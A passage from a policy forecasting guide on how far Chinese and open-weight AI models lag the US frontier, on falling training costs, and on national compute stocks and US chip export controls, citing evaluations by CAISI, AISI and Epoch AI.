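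CAISI reports ability in points, and every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 triplings, and 3^2.3 is about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 has 12.5 times V4's odds on any given task. If V4 has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has about 58%. If V4 has 50%, GPT-5.5 has 93%. (CAISI's later reports define the scale as ten times the odds per 400 points, which would make the ratio 14 instead of 12.5.)

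The ratio assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability in every subject. V4 solved 32% of the hacking challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 71%, an odds ratio of about five. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, they scored 74% and 81%, an odds ratio of 1.5. Averaging easy and hard tasks always makes the ratio smaller than it would be on a single task, but that does not explain why it differs so much between subjects. Because of this difference, a planner worried about hacking should use the hacking results.

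CAISI measures the lag by finding when American models were at V4's level. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a little over eight months before V4. If GPT-5 stood at about 800 points, the American frontier gained 460 points over the next eight and a half months, or 54 a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4's score is 28 points either way, which at that pace equals only about two weeks of progress.

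The choice of tests matters far more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. That put V4 about two months behind, compared with eight months on another set of tests.

### Objections to CAISI's estimate

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI, a government body, probably has its own political agenda. CAISI's report partly answers this objection. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not drop the ones where DeepSeek's V4 did well. It ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a set of graduate-level science questions, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. It also gave all models the same agent software and comparable token budgets.

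These steps do not show that the chosen benchmarks are the right ones. An agency can commit in advance to tests that favour one side, and outsiders cannot rerun PortBench. Hacking makes up a fifth of the overall estimate but is measured by only one benchmark. CAISI tested V4 on some of that benchmark's challenges and estimated the rest statistically. The Decoder also notes that the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap between the two countries, whereas CAISI's chart shows a widening one. These results may be compatible, because CAISI describes a steady lag in time, writing that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months", and a steady lag produces a widening gap in points whenever the leader speeds up.

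CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), lowered the estimated lag from eight months to six. The Chinese model performed about as well as GPT-5.2 overall and about as well as Opus 4.6 at hacking. Going by release dates, it trailed by six months overall and four at hacking. Some of the fall in the overall estimate could come from changes to the tests. CAISI no longer listed ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%, and had added a test of hacking skill. On PortBench, the software test that developers were least able to prepare for, GLM-5.2 showed no measurable progress, scoring 42% to V4's 44%.

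### The other estimates of 2026

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models trail the frontier on the ECI. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of three months for the period since January 2023. This test favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it wins in just 5% of Epoch AI's simulated reruns of the data. The lag grows to six months when the open model's best estimate must be higher than the frontier model's. The average gap of eight points supports the longer figure, since the frontier gains 14 points a year and so takes about seven months to gain eight.

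AISI measured only hacking. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has few of them, and it thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models.

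Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes the larger lag on long attacks as a sign that open models can look strong but generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with the developers of these models. His explanation fits the results, but AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July did not estimate the lag in months, but the results on The Last Ones allow a rough calculation. On average, Kimi K3 got about as far as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released just over five months earlier. Kimi K3 completed the attack once, about three months after Mythos Preview first did. The lag is therefore about five months by average progress and about three by first success, though Kimi K3's one success could easily have been luck.

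UK AISI / CAISI also ran ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The percentages would therefore understate the gap for a defence ministry that cares mainly about that result.

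Another analysis in 2026 used 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. For each benchmark it set thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and counted the months from when the first closed model crossed each threshold to when the first open model did. For example, DeepSeek's R1 crossed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed in September 2024, a lag of 4.3 months. For the open models of 2026, the lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

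The newest figures fall in the middle of this range. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, puts China six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and that Mozilla estimated in September a lag of three to six months for open models. The article's headline figure of "up to nine months" is a projection of how large the gap could become if tighter chip rules and defences against distillation slow Chinese developers, so it does not belong in a data series with measured lags.

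| Published | Estimate | Comparison | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3 months | Open models and the frontier | Epoch AI: ECI, average since 2023 |
| May 2026 | 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | CAISI: nine benchmarks |
| Mid-2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule | Open models and the frontier | Epoch AI: ECI, January to May |
| 2026 | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public | Open and closed models | Score thresholds on 17 benchmarks |
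| July 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 for hacking | GLM-5.2 and US models | CAISI: dates of matching models |
| July 2026 | 4–7 months | Open and closed models, hacking only | AISI: short tasks and simulated attacks |
| July 2026 | None given; 3 or 5 months by calculation | Kimi K3 and US models, hacking only | UK AISI / CAISI: simulated attack |
| October 2026 | 3% of score | Best Chinese and US models | Bloomberg Intelligence: LiveBench |
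| November 2026 | 6–7 months | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Epoch AI, as Tom's Hardware reports |
| November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Chinese and US models | Projection in Tom's Hardware |
| Late 2026 | 6.5 months | Best Chinese and US models | 80,000 Hours: dozens of tests |

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about which date to count from. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's scale, slightly above GPT-5 (August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). Counting from the release of GPT-5, the model it matched, gives a lag of more than eight months. Counting from the last day before a higher-scoring model came out gives five months, provided no other model passed 151.6 before Gemini 3 Pro. CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 uses the first method and Epoch's rule uses the second, so their estimates could differ by three months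 even if they agreed on every score.

Analysts also measure at different points in a follower's release cycle. The lag is shortest on the day the follower releases a new model, then grows by a day each day until the next release. CAISI and AISI measure the lag at the release date, while Epoch averages it over every day, which adds about a month and a half if the follower releases a better model every three months. The best Chinese model also comes from a different company every few months, so a report on one company's model is out of date as a measure of the country once another company does better. CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking led in China in November 2025, and CAISI's later evaluations showed that DeepSeek and then Z.ai had overtaken it by June 2026.

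Contamination makes followers look closer to the leader than they are. Test questions, or close copies of them, can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model for well-known tests. Epoch warns that its estimate may understate the gap because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Private tests can also overstate the gap, because evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. CAISI ran the models on its own cloud servers, so hosting faults probably do not explain the PortBench result.

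Epoch, AISI and the analysis of 17 benchmarks all compare open models with closed ones, and readers often treat the result as the gap between China and the United States. This caused little error in spring 2026. The best Chinese open model on Epoch's scale, Kimi K2.6, scored slightly higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, and the 17-benchmark analysis gave almost the same lags since mid-2024 when it included only Chinese open models. If Chinese companies start keeping their best models closed, the open-model lag will overstate how far behind China is, but it will still be the right figure for a state that relies on downloading models. Z.ai has already delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the risk of cyberattacks.

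Unreleased models affect every estimate in the table. A public lag measures the time between releases, so the gap between what two countries actually have is

public lag + months the leader held its model back − months the follower held its model back

In a hypothetical example, an American company finishes a model four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company finishes a comparable model one month before release. If the releases are eight months apart, the models were finished eleven months apart. American companies held back several models in 2026, which suggests that the real lag is longer than the lag between releases, but nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how long they hold theirs.

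### Lags for countries other than China

The same method works for any country with a model on a shared scale. In the October 2025 edition of Epoch's data, Mistral Medium 3, released by the French company Mistral AI in May 2025, scored 134.2 points. American models first passed that score in September 2024, almost eight months earlier. DeepSeek's R1 update, also from May 2025, scored 139.6, which American models had first passed about five months earlier. This put France nearly three months further behind the United States than China was, though the comparison uses only one model from each country and is a year and a half old.

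Britain's lag depends on whether Google DeepMind counts as British. Epoch's October 2025 table listed the company's models under both the United Kingdom and the United States, and the 2026 table lists them only under the United States. Britain was at or near the frontier in mid-2025 under the first rule, but under the second its lag can't be calculated without a different British developer. A planner should classify the company by asking which government could compel it to hand over the model or stop work on it. Most states have no developer on the scale, so the only lag that applies to them is the one for models they can obtain.

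### Choosing a lag for a forecast

Officials tend to quote a range without saying how it was measured. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China". Khanna (2026), in a letter to the US Commerce Department about CAISI, wrote that Chinese models were potentially only three to six months behind. Results in the table support both ranges, but they come from different tests.

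For general capability, six months is a reasonable central estimate of China's public lag at the end of 2026, with a range of four to nine. Both CAISI's July result and Epoch's stricter rule give six, and the newest figures are only slightly higher. The range extends further above six than below because contamination and unreleased models both hide part of the lag. For hacking, AISI's estimate of four to seven months is a better starting point because AISI tested that skill directly. But the CAISI and AISI estimates date from July or earlier and do not cover GLM-5.3 or its successors.

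These lags all measure how long a follower took to reach a level the leader had already passed, while a planner wants to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

In the example question, the strict threshold was six completions of the simulated attack in ten attempts, which the strongest American models had reached by July 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would reach the threshold between November 2026 and February 2027. A nine-month lag gives April 2027. These dates assume that the April jump is no harder to copy than earlier progress and that the developer publishes the weights immediately. If either assumption is wrong, the date will be later.

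## Estimating when a capability becomes cheap enough for other states

If no developer publishes the weights of a strong enough model, a follower state has to train one itself. When it can do so depends on how soon the cost of training falls to what the state can spend.

### How falling costs spread a capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions. Money buys compute, and compute produces performance:

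p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training, f_h gives the compute it buys, and f_a gives the performance a developer can get from that compute. Cheaper chips raise f_h, and better methods raise f_a.

As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms become more efficient, a fixed level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. The same improvements let a fixed budget buy more performance. This performance effect benefits leaders as much as followers.

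Pilz and colleagues leave the shape of the curves open. A common simplification is that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of performance:

p = k × ln(A × H × i)

H is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, A is algorithmic efficiency, and k sets how much performance extra compute adds. If A × H grows by a factor of g each year, the cost of reaching a given performance p falls by the same factor each year, which is the access effect. A developer who keeps spending the same amount gains k × ln(g) in performance each year, which is the performance effect.

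If a leader spends L and a follower spends B, the gap between them is k × ln(L/B). A and H cancel out, so cheaper chips and better methods do not change the gap as long as both sides have them. The follower eventually reaches every level the leader has passed, but by then the leader has reached a higher one.

In practice, leaders also raise their budgets. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the technique behind the ECI and used it to estimate how much progress came from better methods and how much from extra compute. On its scale, the frontier gained about 0.55 units a year. Better methods would have added about 0.3 with compute held fixed, and cheaper chips would have added roughly another 0.05. A developer with a constant budget would therefore have improved about two-thirds as fast as the frontier and fallen steadily further behind.

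### The waiting time

If a capability costs C to train today and the cost falls by a factor g each year, it will cost C/g^t after t years. A state with a budget of B can afford it when C/g^t = B, so the wait is

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

If a capability costs $1 billion and a state can spend $10 million, the ratio is 100, and ln(100) is about 4.6. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, which means it grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year. If better methods also cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, g is 1.4 × 3, or 4.2, and the wait is 3.2 years. With a factor of six, g is 8.4 and the wait is 2.2 years, and with a factor of 60, g is 84 and the wait is one year.

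Because the formula uses a logarithm, errors in the cost estimate change the wait relatively little. This is useful, since companies rarely publish their costs. If the capability actually cost $2 billion, the wait at the middle rate would be only four months longer. A budget of $100 million would halve all three waits. If the state doubled its budget every year, g would double, and the middle wait would fall from 2.2 years to 1.6.

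### Where the efficiency rates come from

The factor of three comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that their estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The estimate leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning.

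The factor of six comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues, who studied three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta built the models in each family with the same methods but different amounts of compute, so comparing them shows how much compute alone improves performance. The researchers attributed the rest of the frontier's progress to better methods. The result depends heavily on the family. Llama 2 gives a factor of four and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range is from 1 to 50. They excluded distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, because the compute counted for a distilled model doesn't include the larger model's compute.

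The factor of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). The paper tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index. This measures how quickly followers catch up, including gains from distillation and later training stages.

The estimate that the compute needed falls 60-fold a year depends heavily on one score level. It is a weighted average over nine levels, and at one of them the fitted line implies a 30,000-fold fall a year. Leaving out that level lowers the average from 57 to about 25, by calculation from the table in MIRI's full post. The median is 16, and the author's forecast was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A commenter objected that later models are better tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training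 compute partly because they use more when they run. Either effect would make the estimate too high.

Estimates of how fast compute requirements fall also depend on the performance level chosen. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 per year. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that such an estimate can change by about a factor of ten with the level chosen. Old methods need only a little more compute than new ones to reach an easy level but may need far more to reach a hard one, so the apparent saving is larger at harder levels.

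In Epoch AI's article, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho also worked on the estimates of threefold and sixfold, and he warns that his guess might change from day to day.

| Efficiency gain a year | Basis | Wait with $10 million | Wait with $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cheaper chips only | 13.7 years | 6.8 years |
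| 3 times | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues: pre-training | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues: distilled models left out | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI: best guess for all training | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
| 16 times | MIRI: median | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |
| 60 times | MIRI: weighted average | 1.0 year | 0.5 years |

A planner should choose the rate according to the state's situation. A rate of six is reasonable for a state that has to train without learning from anyone else's model, and 10 to 20 suits a state that can distil a stronger one. The cases that Pilz and colleagues collected are a reason not to go higher. The photograph example implies that total cost, including the effect of cheaper chips, fell by a factor of 3.8 a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of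 the price, which implies a factor of 3.2 a year. Both rates are lower than even the 4.2 used in the three-times row.

For the example question, suppose that Mythos Preview, which first completed the simulated attack in April 2026, cost $1 billion to train (an invented figure). Epoch AI's best guess then implies that a state with $10 million could train its own equivalent around January 2028, and its interval implies a range from May 2027 to autumn 2030. All these dates are later than the previous section's estimates for open-weight models, so training matters mainly as a fallback if open-weight models stop being released.

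### Do small developers gain as much as large ones?

The formula assumes that a new method saves everyone the same proportion of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with older and newer methods. They compared the LSTM, a standard design before 2017, with the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Most of the other improvements they tested saved the same small proportion at every scale.

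They extended these trends to the large training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from switching to the Transformer and from dividing compute better between model size and the amount of training data, two changes whose benefits grow with compute. For a very small training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only 20-fold, less than chips improved over a similar period.

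This warning applies to a university laboratory but not to a state with $10 million, which could buy more than 10^24 FLOP at today's chip prices. That is about a hundred million times as much compute as the small run used, and GPT-3 took only about 10^23 FLOP.

Leaders already use the Transformer, so a follower that waits benefits only from methods that appear after the leader trained its model. Gundlach and colleagues credit the switch to the Transformer with a 352-fold gain, which leaves about tenfold for everything else. If that tenfold gain came over the six years from 2017 to 2023, it amounts to about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, even with cheaper chips, a follower would wait more than six years, instead of the two or three that the usual estimates give.

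The six-year estimate is probably too long. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, and their study stops at 2023, before reasoning models. Their experiments were also very small, and Epoch AI points out that they extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. It adds that capabilities kept improving in the year before its article even though training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, trained with the same amount of compute as GPT-3, did much better on a general knowledge test. It estimates from this test that efficiency improved by a factor of two to five each year.

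However, better data also costs money. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. A state would have to buy similar data, create it or copy it from a stronger model. The formula counts only compute, so it omits the cost of data, staff and failed experiments. If these took half of the $10 million, the wait at the middle rate would grow by four months. If the data alone cost more than the whole budget, cheaper compute would not make the capability affordable.

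### Secrecy, rising budgets and ceilings

Other states can use a new method only if they learn about it. Pilz and colleagues contrast OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-2 in 2019 with its 2023 paper on GPT-4, which included almost nothing about how the company built the model. They expected methods to spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers and independent discovery. Anthropic's redactions in METR's 2026 assessment suggest that secrecy has not eased. Independent discovery may be hard for a poorer state. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a study that found the most important past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

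If a follower's methods are d years behind the leader's, and efficiency improves by a factor a each year, secrecy adds

d × ln(a) / ln(g)

to the wait. With a at 6 and g at 8.4, a one-year delay adds ten months and brings the total to three years. A forecaster should not add this to MIRI's estimates, because those come from models that followers actually trained, and so already include any delay.

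As frontier training budgets rise, a state with a fixed budget waits longer for each new generation of models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows compute spending growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These figures cover more than training, but if training budgets grow threefold, the cost of frontier capability will rise from $1 billion this year to $3 billion next year. A state that still has $10 million will then wait about six months longer for next year's capability than for this year's, and another six months longer for the generation after that. A constant lag is therefore realistic only for followers whose budgets grow as fast as the leader's, which may be true of the large Chinese companies.

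Lagging states can catch up more easily on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Classifiers passed 99% accuracy on handwritten digits in the early 2000s, so leaders have had almost nothing to gain on that task since, and others have been able to match them. Some security work has a similar limit. Once a model transcribes intercepted phone calls almost without errors, a better one adds little.

In a contest, the level of capability a state needs depends on its opponent and can change. AISI's 32-step attack has a fixed end, and followers will eventually complete it every time, but a real defender can use newer models to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. Pilz and colleagues note that even a small advantage can be decisive when one side's gain is the other's loss. They also warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour the attacker so strongly that a better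 model is not enough for defence. A planner should therefore forecast both when a follower will match the leader's current offensive capability and when it will be able to beat the defences that exist by then.

### Training cost and running cost

A state that has a model's weights, however it got them, pays only to run the model. The waiting-time formula does not apply to such a state because someone else has paid C.

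Running costs can be very low. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best ones from six to 12 months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, just above the 52 of OpenAI's o1, released almost eight months earlier. The finding covers small models, with up to about 33 billion weights, and Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune these for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. The finding also predates the long hacking tasks of 2026.

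Prices for rented models have also fallen. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year, though the decline varied by task. But a task's cost is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model that uses ten times as many tokens can cancel two years of price cuts. Reasoning models use many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute but made models substantially more expensive to run.

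Other evidence that the best systems are becoming more expensive to run on hard tasks is indirect, because it doesn't track the cost of a single hard task over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month, but the researchers may be giving the agents more tasks rather than more expensive ones. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, which could keep prices high. However, Epoch AI also estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

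Even an open-weight model can be expensive to use on a hard problem. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks at roughly $1,000 each. A state that wanted hundreds of such attacks would need hundreds of thousands of dollars, plus people to choose targets and check results.

For planning, the useful figure is the cost per success, which is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. Suppose an older model costs $50 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, while a newer one costs $200 and succeeds six times in ten. Each success costs $500 with the older model and about $333 with the newer one, so the newer model is cheaper to attack with even though each attempt costs more. The number of attempts a state can run at once also matters. A state with one graphics card may have the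 same model as a state with a data centre but be able to attack far fewer networks at the same time.

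## Estimating a country's computing power and the effect of export controls

What a state can train, and how many copies of a model it can run, both depend on the chips it can use. Governments rarely publish that number, so analysts add it up from several sources:

usable compute = chips made at home + legal imports + smuggled chips + capacity rented abroad − retired chips

A country's electricity supply sets an upper limit on its total computing power. Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by its theoretical speed relative to the H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. This measure leaves out memory, software and the links between chips, so it overstates the performance of Chinese hardware, whose software is less mature.

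### Chips made at home

A factory prints many copies of a circuit, called dies, on a silicon wafer and discards the faulty ones. A packaging plant then joins the good dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. The scarcer of the two parts limits output:

chips = the smaller of (wafers × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per chip) and (memory supply ÷ memory per chip)

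Yield, the share of dies that are good, falls exponentially as dies get larger. In the simplest model it is e^(−area × defects per unit of area). Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used two dies of about 665 mm² in its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and two of about 400 mm² in the 2026 Ascend 950. If there were 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a rate invented for illustration, the yield would be 14% for the larger die and 30% for the smaller. A standard wafer would then give about 11 good large dies or 43 good small ones.

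SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, the main Chinese chip factory, can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that Ascend chips need at most 20,000 of them. At 43 good dies per wafer and two dies per chip, 20,000 wafers a month would make about five million chips a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 1.5 million in 2026 because it doesn't have enough memory to make more.

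Epoch AI reached that figure by adding up the memory available for each type of chip. About 750,000 chips use slower, more plentiful memory that is probably Chinese. Another 430,000 use either Samsung HBM that Huawei stockpiled or HBM smuggled in during 2025. About 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and about 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. A third of the year's output therefore depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes the stockpile runs out in 2026. The supply of Chinese HBM is also uncertain. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker yet produces it in volume.

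Huawei's 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power. David Feith, who argued for export controls in testimony in June 2026, cited a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, equivalent to between 210,000 and 550,000 H100s. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

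### Imports, smuggling and rental

Legal imports used to be China's main source of AI chips. In 2024, China legally received about a million Nvidia chips, while Huawei made 200,000, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. By May 2026, Nvidia's chief executive was putting the company's share of the Chinese market at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

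Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI treats as close to a minimum. Its median estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In customs records, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The two figures should match, so the gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it.

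Rented cloud capacity is the hardest to count because no chip crosses the Chinese border. King (2026) estimated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's compute.

The table gives rough figures for China's computing power at the end of 2026, in H100-equivalents. The first row is inferred from Epoch AI's remark that the documented smuggled computing power equals about a quarter of what China bought legally or made.

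| Source | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and home production to 2025 | 1.2 million | Not stated |
| Smuggled to 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | 210,000 at the lowest |
| Nvidia H200 imports in 2026 | Near zero | Up to about 900,000 if Washington and Beijing had both allowed them |
| **Total owned** | **2.7 million** | **2.4 to 3.7 million, varying smuggling alone** |
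| Rented abroad | 1.6 million | Very uncertain |

The total leaves out smuggling in 2026, retired chips and the smaller Chinese chipmakers. Even so, it is close to the estimate of roughly 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which is also based on supply.

A companion ChinaTalk article instead estimates the fleet from the computing power Chinese models need. It calculates that training and serving them takes at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes that 20% of the whole fleet is in use, which again gives a total of 2.8 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the 20% comes from conversations and other people's guesses, and assuming 40% would reduce the total to 1.4 million.

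At this scale, China is short of chips but not of electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power need of those 15 million at just over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. At that rate, China's 2.7 million would need about two gigawatts, or perhaps three times that if its chips are less efficient. An essay, *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026), gives China's generating capacity as about 3,400 gigawatts, two and a half times the American total. It also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the United States will be 47 gigawatts short of power by 2028, which could leave it with more chips than it can run.

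### The United States, the Gulf, Europe and India

Epoch AI's customs data suggest that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That makes China's stock about 14% of the American one, the same ratio that the brokerage Bernstein gave for 2025, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. The figure of less than 4% compares Huawei's output in one year with Nvidia's, wherever the chips go. The 5% in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* is the share of world compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. A planner who combined these ratios in one series would mistake differences in what they measure for a collapse or recovery in China's relative computing power.

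The remaining 18% is spread over Europe, the Gulf, India, Japan, South Korea and other countries. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so this share would be roughly four million. Much of it belongs to American companies. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute. A data centre in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi may therefore add little to what the host government can use without an American company's consent.

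The plans of these states differ greatly in size. The United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. At 0.7 kilowatts each, that is enough power for about seven million H100-equivalents, more than twice what China owns. In February 2025, the European Commission planned a few "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By late 2025, India's government was offering researchers and companies subsidised use of about 38,000 chips. Only India's figure counts chips already in place. The Gulf plans depend on American licences and regional peace. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

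The United States and China are still the only two centres for training frontier models. Poleg calculates from Epoch AI's database of notable models that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train such models.

Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion weights, which fill 750 gigabytes at one byte each. Eight chips with 144 gigabytes of memory each, such as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, could hold one copy, and India's 38,000 chips could hold thousands. For the example question, national compute therefore mainly affects how many attacks a state can run at once.

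### US controls from October 2022 to January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the American export controls. Its October 2022 rule restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that stayed below the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules and extended them to chips sent to other countries for companies headquartered in China. The US government also persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment (American Action Forum, *Beyond Chips*).

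In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls (CSIS, *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*). That rule now does the most to limit Huawei. In January 2025, another rule required chip factories outside China to check whom they were making advanced chips for.

The AI Diffusion Rule, also from January 2025, was far broader. It divided the world into three tiers, with few limits on close allies and China shut out. Most countries were in the middle tier, with an allocation of around 50,000 H100-equivalents each, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Any forecast that used those allocations to predict middle-tier countries' compute would have assumed limits that never applied.

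The United States then loosened one control through BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials would consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming a refusal. The Federal Register text limits shipments of each product to China to half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States. CNAS (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them in the United States, which would allow 850,000 for China.

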